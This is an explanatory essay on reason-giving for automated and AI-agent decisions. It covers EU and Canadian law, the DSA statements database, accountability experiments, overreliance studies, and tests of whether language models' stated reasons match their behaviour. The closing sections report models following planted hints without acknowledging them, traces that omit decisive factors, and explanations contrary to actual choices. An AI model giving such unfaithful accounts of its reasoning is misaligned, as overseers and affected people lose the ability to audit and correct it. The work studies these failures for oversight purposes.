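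The EU's Court of Justice has treated an earlier step in a process as a decision in at least one case. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency calculated a score and a bank used it to refuse a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could have said that it decided nothing, and the bank might not have known how the agency calculated the score. De Cooman notes that one of the main controversies about this part of the GDPR had been what counts as the decision in a process with several stages.

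The *SCHUFA* ruling might help if one company's agent labelled passengers and another company's agent acted on the labels. It adds less within a single airline, because Marta can already ask about the refusal, and the label is part of the logic behind it. Under the ruling, a database entry counts as a decision only if a significant outcome depends heavily on it, and the airline may not know which entries those are until something goes wrong.

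Canada's directive covers more of the decision process because it applies to any "related assessment" of a client as well as the decision itself. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive would probably cover a system that only labelled passengers for a human. But the department would have to give an individual explanation only when a denial or regulatory action followed, so it would not have to explain a wrong label that had not yet led to either.

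Some harm doesn't take the form of a decision. An agent might answer one passenger's messages more slowly than others, offer her worse alternatives and leave a discouraging note in her file. Each action could be too minor to count as significant under the GDPR, and she hasn't applied for anything that could be refused. If an agent deletes a colleague's figures from a shared spreadsheet, the colleague may lose a day's work, but none of these rules would normally require the operator to explain the deletion.

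Agents also make it harder to sort systems by impact in advance. A Canadian department completes its impact assessment before using a system and must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. That works for software that only approves or rejects claims. But an agent with access to e-mail, bookings and payments can combine them in ways the assessment doesn't cover, and its actions may range from changing a seat to cancelling a family's trip. An operator could instead assign an impact level to each tool, and to combinations it knows to be risky, so that cancelling a booking always triggers an explanation and looking one up never does. Refusals would need a separate rule, since an agent can refuse without using a tool.

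Automatic logs are the only part of these regimes designed to track a system's smaller steps, and the AI Act requires them only for high-risk systems. The closest legal precedent for routinely giving reasons in very large numbers is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to explain each restriction they place on a user's content.

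## What happens when reasons are produced in bulk

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on social networks, online marketplaces, app stores and other services that carry their users' content. Under Article 17, a company that hosts such content must explain itself, without being asked, whenever it restricts an item or an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. If a social network removes Marta's angry review of her airline, for example, it must send her a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement has to cover the restriction and how long it lasts, the facts the network relied on, any use of automation, the law or contract term it applied, why the review falls under it, and how she can challenge the removal.

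The network must also file an entry about the removal in the European Commission's public Transparency Database. This entry contains less than the message to Marta. For privacy, it leaves out her name and the review itself, and the official list of fields, *API and Schema*, includes none for how to challenge the decision. A researcher can see when the network removed a text and under what category, but can't check whether the text broke the rule. Research on the database covers only these public entries, so the messages that users receive may be better than its findings suggest.

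The database listed 4,703,188,975 statements on 16 November 2026, according to Brandes. That figure probably covers only recent months, since the database's home page counts only the last 180 days. The European Commission's total on that page is 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms, or about 21 million a day. At one minute per statement, reading them all would take about 44,000 people working eight hours a day. A few marketplaces account for much of the volume. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a compilation of the official data, puts Google Shopping's removals of product listings alone at hundreds of millions a month.

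Companies can clearly produce reasons by default in very large numbers, but it is less clear whether anybody can use them. Software already makes 43 per cent of these decisions without a human, so the platforms are in a similar position to an operator with a busy AI agent.

### What 25 statements contained

Brandes wanted to define what a record must contain for someone who wasn't present to use it. That reader should be able to explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, repeat it and challenge it. Brandes proposes ten questions that a record must answer, and defends each by imagining a record that answers only the other nine. For example, nobody can repeat a decision if the record omits the rule, or tell when it has lapsed if the record omits the conditions it depends on.

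Brandes then checked which questions could be answered in the database's 35 fields, and how many of 25 real statements answered them in full. Under the original grading rule, a full answer about the rule or the facts had to name a feature or behaviour of the item. A stricter reading required it to state a fact about that particular item.

| Question | Room in the database | Full answers out of 25 | Full answers, stricter reading |
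|---|---|---|---|
| What did somebody assert, and who? | Partial | 7 | 1 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | None | 0 | 0 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Full | 7 | 1 |
| Who or what decided? | Full | 25 | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Full | 7 | 1 |
| What restriction followed, where and for how long? | Full | 25 | 25 |
| What does the decision not establish? | Partial | 0 | 0 |
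| What must stay true for it to stand? | None | 1 | 0 |
| Can anyone repeat the decision? | None | 0 | 0 |
| Where, and on what grounds, can anyone challenge it? | None | 0 | 0 |

The statements did well on questions that a platform can answer from a fixed list, such as what kind of restriction it imposed, but badly on reasons. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the database has a field for that explanation. Fifteen of these restated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three cited a narrower rule without connecting it to the item. Brandes had predicted that most statements would fully explain why the item broke the rule.

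On the stricter reading, 24 of the 25 failed. The two readings differ on six statements, with reasons such as "Photo Quality Issue", which one platform gave for rejecting a photograph. That helps a little, but the person who posted the photo still has to guess whether it was blurred, too dark or too small. The only statement that passed on both readings was about a browser extension, which the platform removed for requesting two named permissions it didn't use. The developer could check that claim in the code and then fix the extension or dispute the removal.

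Free text rarely made up for the missing fields. One statement described the user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which at least indicates some doubt. Another told a host that updating some registration information would allow short-term stays again. None described how to challenge the decision, though this matters less because Article 17 requires the message to the user to include that information.

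Some platforms filled in required fields without giving the information requested. One entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts it relied on. Another admitted that its team did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement. A third gave five possible reasons for a single restriction. Its keyword suggested that the problem was content not written in German, but it had recorded the content's language as German. Brandes concludes that when a field is required, platforms will enter something, but it may not answer the question.

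The study is tiny and has one author. Brandes put the database's 396 platforms in random order and took one statement from each until there were 25, of which 23 came from a single day. Even if every grade is right, the share of platforms that fail to explain why the rule applied could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 86 per cent. The result also doesn't carry over to the billions of statements as a whole, because a national news site counts for as much in the sample as a giant marketplace. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes alone checked the grades. Brandes also adopted the stricter reading only after seeing the first 13 statements. The copied date and the word "VIDE" are sounder evidence of a narrower point, because one example is enough to show that such entries get through. They don't show how often that happens.

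### What a computer can check

"VIDE" got through because the database's software checks the form of an entry. It rejects a statement that lacks a required field or has "maybe" where the only options are "yes" and "no", but it accepts almost any words in a free-text field. The European Commission also runs consistency checks on the data, according to its *General FAQ*. Those might catch a contradiction between two fields, but not a vague or untrue explanation.

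Brandes distinguishes four easily confused properties. A record has *conformance* if it is well formed, with every required field filled and no end date before its start date. It has *adequacy* if its answers are specific enough to use, and *fidelity* if its account of the decision is true. The *merits* concern whether the decision itself was right.

Marta's refund shows that a reason can be a true record of a wrong decision. "We refused because you changed your plans" is well formed and specific, and it accurately states why the agent refused. But Marta had not changed her plans, and she can find the mistake because the record is true. If the agent had added that it checked the status of her outbound flight when it hadn't, the record would be false as well.

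A program can check conformance from the record alone because it checks only the form, which makes the check easy to pass. In a record format Brandes had designed earlier, a record could pass validation with all 19 answer fields blank. Brandes also made small changes to three sample records, producing 164 damaged versions. Validation caught all 51 versions that were missing a required section, but none of the other 113, which had faults such as an emptied field or a rule that cited evidence not in the record. Brandes chose the faults, so these results illustrate the weakness but don't measure how common it is in practice.

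The same kind of program can't establish fidelity, because a true record and a false one can have the same form. Brandes demonstrated this with an invented dispute about how to label an item in a dataset. The true version of the record showed that the reviewers had disagreed, while the false version showed them as unanimous. The false version passed every check, and a careful human reader would have found nothing wrong with it either. To detect the error, somebody would have to compare the record with the voting system's log.

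Judging whether a reason is adequate takes a reader who understands the content, as Brandes learned from the sample records supplied with that earlier format. The records all passed the checks, but they came from a template, so a dispute over a label had the same route of challenge as the admission of a piece of software. A program could detect this copying by comparing many records, but not by looking at one. A language model could also act as the reader, as it did for the 25 statements, but its judgement would depend heavily on the standard it applied. When the standard changed, the number of statements counted as explaining why the rule applied fell from seven to one.

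Checking the merits means applying the rule to the evidence. In another of Brandes's invented cases, a system flagged a change to a clinical trial's main outcome under a rule that covered only changes made after enrolment began. The record showed that enrolment began after the change, so the flag was wrong. None of the general checks detected the error, because none could apply the rule, but a person who repeated the decision from the record would have reached a different answer. A programmer could write a check for that one rule, but an airline whose agent handles refunds, cancellations and complaints would need many such checks, and some of its rules would call for judgement.

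An operator could therefore truthfully report that its agent gives a reason for 100 per cent of its actions, but readers could infer almost nothing from this figure about how good the reasons are.

### Differences between platforms

In larger studies, researchers can't read each statement as closely, but they can compare platforms. In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) used 3.52 billion statements that major social media platforms submitted over 20 months. They concluded that the database falls short of its aims, partly because its design leaves out information that outsiders need to scrutinise decisions.

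The largest platforms also have to publish periodic reports with totals for their moderation. A more recent paper, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), compares those totals with the database, covering 630 million statements from eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025. The table gives the paper's counts of actions that each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, and the typical delay between a decision and its public entry. The delay does not show when the user received an explanation.

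| Platform | Median delay in days | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.8 | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| LinkedIn | Almost 0 | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Pinterest | Almost 0 | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Snapchat | Almost 0 | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| TikTok | 17.6 | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
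| X | 30.9 | None | 20.9 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 1.0 | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

The number of actions in a platform's report should be about the same as the number it enters in the database. YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it entered in the database, while Facebook's two figures differ by only about 7 per cent. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is more accurate. The gaps might come from reporting errors or from differences in how platforms count actions or interpret the rules. Any action that a platform left out of both sources would not appear in the comparison.

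Other entries look wrong. X classed almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements as concerning synthetic media. It also reported making practically all of its decisions without automation and on the day users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. Promptness and completeness didn't always go together. Of the eight platforms, TikTok filed the most complete statements but had the second-longest delays. Snapchat filed promptly but put 93 per cent of its statements in the catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

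Heavy use of standard categories is an old problem with the database. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate by Kaushal and colleagues that more than 99.8 per cent of statements rely on the platform's own terms and not on a law. It also cites the finding by Groesch and colleagues that nearly half the platforms analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the required category. Platforms have obvious motives for giving general reasons, which take less work and are harder to dispute.

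Ranucci and colleagues think the form is partly to blame. One of its 17 categories is a catch-all, and some of its keywords, such as nudity and age restrictions, overlap with more specific categories. Anything a platform's terms prohibit also counts as a violation of those terms, so a specific category and the catch-all can both be accurate, and platforms have no rule for choosing between them. The form also lacks a category for some ordinary commercial rules, such as a requirement that sellers verify their identity.

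To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, sort the terms and policies of 31 online services into the database's categories. The model used the catch-all for 21 per cent of its assignments, more than any other category, even though a model can't be sued. This is weak evidence, because one researcher, who had no formal legal training, checked 75 passages and agreed with only 12 per cent of the model's uses of the catch-all. The overlap between the categories is better evidence because anyone can see it in the published form.

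An airline that gave its agent a list of reasons could easily repeat the mistake. Marta's agent could have recorded the cause as "something else". An agent might choose that option whenever a case is confusing, so auditors would learn least about the refusals that most need checking. Requiring explanations for "something else" might help, but an airline would still have to read some of them.

The database has still been useful. Trujillo and colleagues could find the mismatches only because platforms had to file a statement for each action. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million statements from the database's first months, found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and uniformly across Europe. Both studies got their main results from fixed fields, such as dates and yes-or-no answers about automation, which resemble an action log more than a set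 of reasons. The European Commission offers researchers a lighter version of the data that omits the main free-text explanations. For spotting patterns, a good action log may provide much of what written reasons would.

### How record-keeping changes the people who do it

People who know somebody may inspect their records can respond by working more carefully or making the records look better. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems at work. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them described the changes as positive. They mentioned better compliance, efficiency and employee wellbeing, and one said colleagues had become more serious about documenting relevant information.

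Twenty-two per cent of respondents had seen employees change their behaviour after record-keeping began, often for the better. But 23 respondents reported that colleagues had tried to resist or evade it. One described people making "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" and reversing them after the audit. KPIs, or key performance indicators, are targets that managers use to judge performance, so they give people a reason to alter records. Forty-seven per cent of respondents worked where managers used the records to monitor or improve staff performance.

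Some respondents were describing colleagues who lacked the skills to use the system, or who became depressed and less focused, so it would be wrong to conclude that 23 workplaces falsify their records. Chappidi and colleagues also list ways staff may manipulate records, such as adjusting the timing of an entry or interpreting an event favourably, but they did not count how often these happen.

The researchers recruited their respondents through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They screened 400 people with software development experience and invited those who reported having worked with algorithmic systems, until they had 100. Such a panel can show what kinds of things happen. Although the account of the audit comes from one anonymous person, it is a good reason not to rely on records that the people being audited can edit.

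The survey is much less useful for estimating how common these things are. The respondents were not a random sample of any profession, most had no more than five years of experience, and nobody checked their accounts against their employers' records. Evasion could be more common than they reported, because people who alter records successfully tend not to be noticed. The 50 favourable answers have a similar weakness, since people may approve of a system they helped to introduce.

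The managers who run an AI agent may have targets to meet too. Before an audit, an airline's staff could use a language model to rewrite a million stored reasons overnight, each in different words, which no team of clerks could do. To guard against this, the airline could send a copy of each reason to an outside organisation as soon as the agent writes it, so that an auditor could spot any later change. The copy would not help if the reason was false when the agent wrote it.

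## Experiments on people who write and read explanations

Workers' accounts of how record-keeping seemed to change their colleagues can't establish what caused the change, but experiments can. Psychologists have told a random half of their participants that they would have to justify a decision, then compared the two halves' decisions. Computer scientists have run similar experiments on readers, showing some people an AI system's answer with an explanation and others only the answer.

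### When having to justify a decision helps

In this research, *accountability* means expecting to have to justify oneself to somebody. This is looser than Bovens's definition because the audience may have no power to act on the justification. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that accountability could weaken a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer, has a legitimate reason for asking, and cares more about how people reached a decision than about how it turned out.

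People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that some people move towards the audience's view and return to their old view once the audience has gone. People who have already committed themselves to a decision can't change it, so they instead put their effort into working out why they were right and their critics wrong, and they become more rigid.

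In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) list both good and bad effects of accountability on judgment. In some experiments, accountable people estimated probabilities more accurately and took evidence against their hypotheses more seriously. In others, they stuck with failing projects, let uninformative details distract them and avoided risks indiscriminately. Tetlock's summary to Beck was that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

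If a human clerk did the airline agent's job and explained a refusal only after Marta complained, the clerk would already have decided and would know exactly what Marta thinks. A clerk who sends her a reason with every refusal knows beforehand that a reason is due, but can also guess that she wants the money. A clerk who files a reason for an auditor probably fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions best, because the auditor might object to either a wrongful refusal or an overgenerous refund.

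The advice to judge people on how they decide is less secure. It avoids punishing people for bad luck and removes one motive for manipulating results. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose every year and shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. But people judged on their methods can put their effort into looking rigorous. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, also see blind spots in the research that favours this approach.

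A ten-month forecasting tournament that began in August 2014 scored some participants on how accurately they predicted world events and others on how they went about it, including how useful other forecasters found their written justifications. As a group, the people scored on accuracy made better predictions, but those scored on method wrote more persuasive justifications. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6 per cent of views of the method group's justifications and 8.2 per cent of views of the accuracy group's. When readers did change their forecasts, the improvement was about the same whichever group had written the justification. An operator that graded its staff on their reasons might therefore get more convincing reasons without getting better decisions.

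### Judges who wrote their reasons first

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018) tested the old claim that writing reasons disciplines a judge. According to the dissertation version of the study, Liu gave 145 serving judges in China's Zhejiang province the same criminal case. Robbers had taken a handbag containing 80,360 yuan from a Ms Long. She chased them in her car and hit their motorcycle, and one of the robbers died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or gone too far, which would make it manslaughter, and then choose a sentence.

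Half the judges also read that Ms Long was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, so it should not have affected this one. Liu had some judges decide immediately, others first write down the legal and factual reasons for each of the two possible verdicts, and the rest wait at least a minute before deciding.

| Procedure | Average sentence, judges who knew of the bribe | Average sentence, judges who did not |
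|---|---|---|
| Decide immediately | 2.04 years | 0.74 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years |
| Wait a minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years |

Knowing about the bribe added about 1.3 years to the sentence among judges who decided immediately, compared with about a third of a year among those who wrote first. This is a large reduction, but each group had fewer than 30 judges, and the true reduction could plausibly be anything from nothing to about two years. The verdicts showed no clear effect.

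Having to wait a minute worked about as well as writing reasons, which suggests that the benefit came from thinking longer rather than from writing. Judges who wrote reasons took 322 seconds on average, those who had to wait took 284, and those who could decide immediately took 206. The writers were also less confident in their decisions, at 64 per cent against 72 per cent for those who could decide immediately. I think their lower confidence is a good sign here, because many judges' first reaction was partly to the bribe.

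Liu also checked whether writing made judges ignore facts that should count. In a second case, half the judges learned that a thief had recently been in prison for stealing, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. This added about a year to the sentence, both among judges who decided immediately and among those who wrote first. Writing therefore seems to have reduced the influence of the improper fact without reducing that of the proper one.

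The judges in the bribery case had to argue for both verdicts, whereas most duties to give reasons require an argument only for the outcome the writer has chosen. In the published article, Liu reports that delegating the writing of reasons, much as judges let law clerks draft their opinions, reinforced the judges' biases. Liu and Li (2024) expected a similar effect when a judge decides, an AI system drafts the reasoning and the judge revises it, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence.

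Reasons written after a decision can also hide what influenced it. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the irrelevant facts did. Yet according to Liu, the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned those facts. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found that Chinese judges could use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased decision. An auditor who read only the opinions would have missed the problem in both countries.

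### Explanations that people had to ask for

Most pre-2025 experiments on people who read explanations used narrow or simulated AI systems that sorted reviews or recognised food. We can't infer current models' error rates from those systems' error rates, but the way people respond to AI advice may have changed less.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, came closest to comparing explanations by default with explanations on request. They analysed results from 199 people recruited online. For each picture of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and confidently suggested replacing another.

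Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a warning when the system was unsure. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation, make their own choice before seeing them, or wait 30 seconds for them. Another group had no AI help. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient to remove.

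| Result | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Accepting an AI system's wrong answer is called *overreliance*. The designs that made people think first reduced it by a quarter, but when the system was wrong, people with no help still did far better. These designs also didn't improve overall accuracy, presumably because people rejected some good advice too.

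The experiment is weaker evidence for explanations on request than it first appears. The figures combine all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs, so the effect of the button alone is unclear. The button also hid both the suggestion and the explanation. An airline that sends Marta a refusal can hide only the reason until she asks, and nobody in this experiment saw a suggestion with a button that revealed only the explanation.

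The designs that made participants think seemed more complex to them. When the system was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An operator that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with the one that helps users catch the fewest mistakes. But the average differences in liking and trust were small and could have been due to chance.

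The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. Overreliance fell from 77 to 57 per cent among high scorers and from 50 to 37 per cent among the rest, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The high scorers were also the ones who liked and trusted the more demanding designs less. If the same held for airline customers, a system that relied on people to think hard about a reason would mostly help those who enjoy doing so.

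### When explanations persuade and when they help people check

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested explanations from an AI system about as accurate as the people it advised. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. People who saw the system's answer and a confidence score did better than people or the system alone. Adding an explanation did not improve their results further, but it made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

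This happened even though participants had a reason to look for mistakes. In the review tasks, the system was right 84 per cent of the time. People earned a bonus only for scores above 90 per cent, so they could not win it by copying the system's answers. The logic questions are the closest to what an AI agent does now. No software at the time could write a reasonable explanation for them, so the researchers supplied a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A current language model can write such arguments by itself.

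The same paper helps explain why earlier studies were more encouraging. In one, people spotted fake reviews 51 per cent of the time, an AI system 87 per cent, and people with the system's help 75 per cent. When a system is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their score. So an operator that sees accuracy rise after adding explanations can't conclude that its staff are catching more errors.

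A pilot study suggested one remedy, which is to highlight evidence for the system's second choice as well as its first. People who saw both were less inclined to accept the system's mistakes, though their overall accuracy did not improve. The method resembles Liu's exercise for judges, except that here the reader, rather than the writer, sees both sides.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a more general account, in which people weigh the effort of reading an explanation against its benefits. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI system suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check. They helped little when the maze was easy or when using the explanation took as much work as solving the maze. Paying people more for correct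 answers also reduced overreliance.

This account fits the other results reasonably well. Highlighted words in a beer review don't save much work, because the reader still has to read the review to know whether the words are representative. The account also explains why Marta can dispute "You changed your plans" immediately, while Jonas can't check it at all. A supervisor can check it, but only by opening the booking and looking up the flight.

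### Experiments with language models and agents

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People who saw the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect how confident the model was made people's estimates more accurate.

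In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 people who used a model to answer factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as they had with the beer reviews. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check sources, and they can notice a contradiction without checking anything else. An agent that wrote more polished explanations might remove the contradiction without correcting the answer.

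The experiments above concerned answers rather than actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making card payments. The agent wrote a plan before carrying it out, and people could step in during planning or execution. Their involvement could help, but they also put too much trust in plans that looked plausible. A plan describes what the agent will do and may not explain why, so it is not quite a reason. But it is the same kind of text, and people in this study read it while they could still prevent the action.

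### Two ways to create false assurance

Explanations can create false assurance when they are wrong but people read and believe them. The experiments with reviews, logic questions and language models all provide evidence of this. Explanations can also create false assurance when there are so many that nobody reads them. A manager who knows that the agent files a reason for every refusal may assume that somebody would have noticed a bad one.

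There is less evidence for the second mechanism. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom evaluate each explanation and instead treat the presence of explanations as a general sign of competence. That would account for their results, but their participants answered only 26 questions in about 15 minutes. None of these experiments gave people a thousand explanations a day for a month, which is closer to what an airline's supervisor would face.

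Suppose a supervisor reads a randomly chosen share *r* of an agent's reasons and has a chance *d* of noticing an error when reading one. The share of errors caught is then *r* × *d*. With *r* at 10 per cent and *d* at 50 per cent, the airline catches 5 per cent of its errors. Hiring a second supervisor would double *r* and raise the total to 10 per cent. Linking each reason to the booking record might raise *d* to 80 per cent and the total to 8 per cent. Longer reasons could lower both *r* and *d*, since they take more time to read and may be more convincing.

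An airline could find out whether its supervisors are skipping the reasons or believing them too readily by planting faulty reasons among the real ones. Some would be absurd, such as a refusal that cites the weather on another continent, and others would be plausible but contradicted by the booking. Supervisors who approve the absurd ones aren't reading, while those who catch the absurd ones but approve the plausible ones are believing what they read. Showing reasons only on request would give people fewer to read, but a wrong reason would be just as persuasive to the person who asked for it.

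### What carries over to AI agents

The experiments on readers tested the effect of showing people reasons, so they give an operator no grounds to stop recording them. A reason in a file can't persuade a supervisor who never opens it, although its existence may still reassure a manager. An airline worried about overreliance could keep recording a reason for every refusal, but show supervisors the booking record and ask for their own decision before revealing the agent's reason.

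Most participants judged an answer without knowing the correct one, so the results are a better guide to how Jonas or a supervisor would react than to how Marta would. The results suggest that people who know the facts should see the reason early.

The experiments on writers transfer less easily to agents, because they involved people with reputations to protect, and an agent has none. Telling an agent that an auditor may read its reasons might change what it writes, but Lerner and Tetlock's review doesn't show that the agent would make the same effort a person makes to avoid embarrassment. Liu's result is more promising because it seems to depend on deliberation. A language model does its work while producing text, so a minute's wait would not help it, but writing out the case for each outcome might.

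An airline could test this cheaply. For a random half of refund requests, its agent would write the best case for paying and the best case for refusing before it decided, and for the other half it would decide first and then explain. Staff who didn't know which method the agent had used would check a sample from each half against the booking records. If the first method produced fewer wrong refusals, the airline would have a good reason to require the agent to write both cases before every decision, even if no customer or supervisor read them.

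## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour

Making an agent argue both sides before it decides helps only if the writing influences the decision, and an auditor can learn from the agent's stated reasons only if they match what drove its actions. Researchers can't check either condition from the text alone, so they change something the model sees and compare what it does with what it writes.

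### How a faithfulness test works

In the usual test, researchers change one input, keep everything else the same, and check whether the model's action changes. If it does but the stated reason doesn't mention that input, the reason has left out something that affected the action. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls this a counterfactual test.

Suppose the airline's engineers suspect that a note in Marta's file, "complains often", affects whether the agent refunds her. A language model can respond differently to the same request, so they run hers 100 times without the note and 100 times with it. Refusals rise from 30 to 70. If the note never makes the agent more generous, it caused about 40 of those 70 refusals. Only 10 of the 70 stated reasons mention the note. Even if it caused all 10 of those refusals, the agent acknowledged it in only about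 a quarter of the refusals it caused.

The number of runs determines how small an effect the test can reliably detect. OpenAI uses a similar design, sampling a model several times with and without a change, and has had to filter out cases where random variation hides the effect. With 100 runs of each version, a jump from 30 refusals to 70 is far too large to be chance, but the engineers could easily miss a rise from 30 to 33. They would need several thousand runs of each version to detect a rise that small reliably.

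Researchers can also start from the stated reason. If an agent says it refused to pay because the record gives "change of plan" as the reason for cancelling, they can change the record to show that the airline cancelled and check whether the agent then pays. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own explanations, describes a test of this kind, in which researchers build the second input from the factors that the model called decisive.

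Neither approach can show that an account is complete. Even if all 70 reasons had mentioned the note, the engineers would have learned nothing about the rest of the file. Some items may matter only together, and twenty items that could each be present or absent make over a million combinations. Changing one item at a time also fails when either of two causes would be enough. If the note and "change of plan" would each be enough to make the agent refuse Marta, it will still refuse when either one is removed, so both will look irrelevant. Other causes, such as a general tendency to refuse acquired in training, aren't in the file at all.

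### Hints that models followed without mentioning them

The first tests of this kind on language models mostly used exam questions with a hint added. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints such as an expert's suggested answer changed models' answers, although the models' written reasoning never mentioned the hints. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, it probably wasn't relying on its written reasoning. They found that models relied on it much more for some tasks than for others.

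In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether two models that write a reasoning trace before answering would mention a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an auditor can't treat length as evidence that a trace is honest.

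Young repeated this test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer and information from a leaked source. The 41,832 runs amount to seven per model per question, presumably one without a hint and one with each kind. When a hint changed a model's answer, the share of cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. An airline that switches models should therefore test the new one, even if the old one did well.

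The rates also depend on the grader. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A small difference between two models may therefore mean little, especially if different researchers tested them.

Planted hints are artificial, and newer work tries to avoid them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changes ordinary features of a prompt and checks whether an explanation of the model's behaviour predicts the result. It reports traces that omitted important parts of a decision, and actions that nobody could have predicted from the trace even though it gave no incorrect cause. It also cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that models contradicted themselves. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

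*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion by testing whether a model's explanations help other language models predict what it will do in similar cases. For the best-performing models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A predictor that was right in 80 cases out of 100 without explanations would be right in about 87 with them, provided they didn't make any of its correct predictions wrong.

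However, the same paper includes a dilemma about whether a car should swerve to avoid pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, a model chose to swerve, contrary to its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question. So a model's explanations can be informative on average and still mislead an auditor looking for discrimination.

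### Reasons written before an action and reasons given later

An operator has a strong reason to save the text a model writes before acting if that text is more informative than what the model writes afterwards. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared models' reasoning traces with the answers they showed to users in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

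| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the trace and the visible answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

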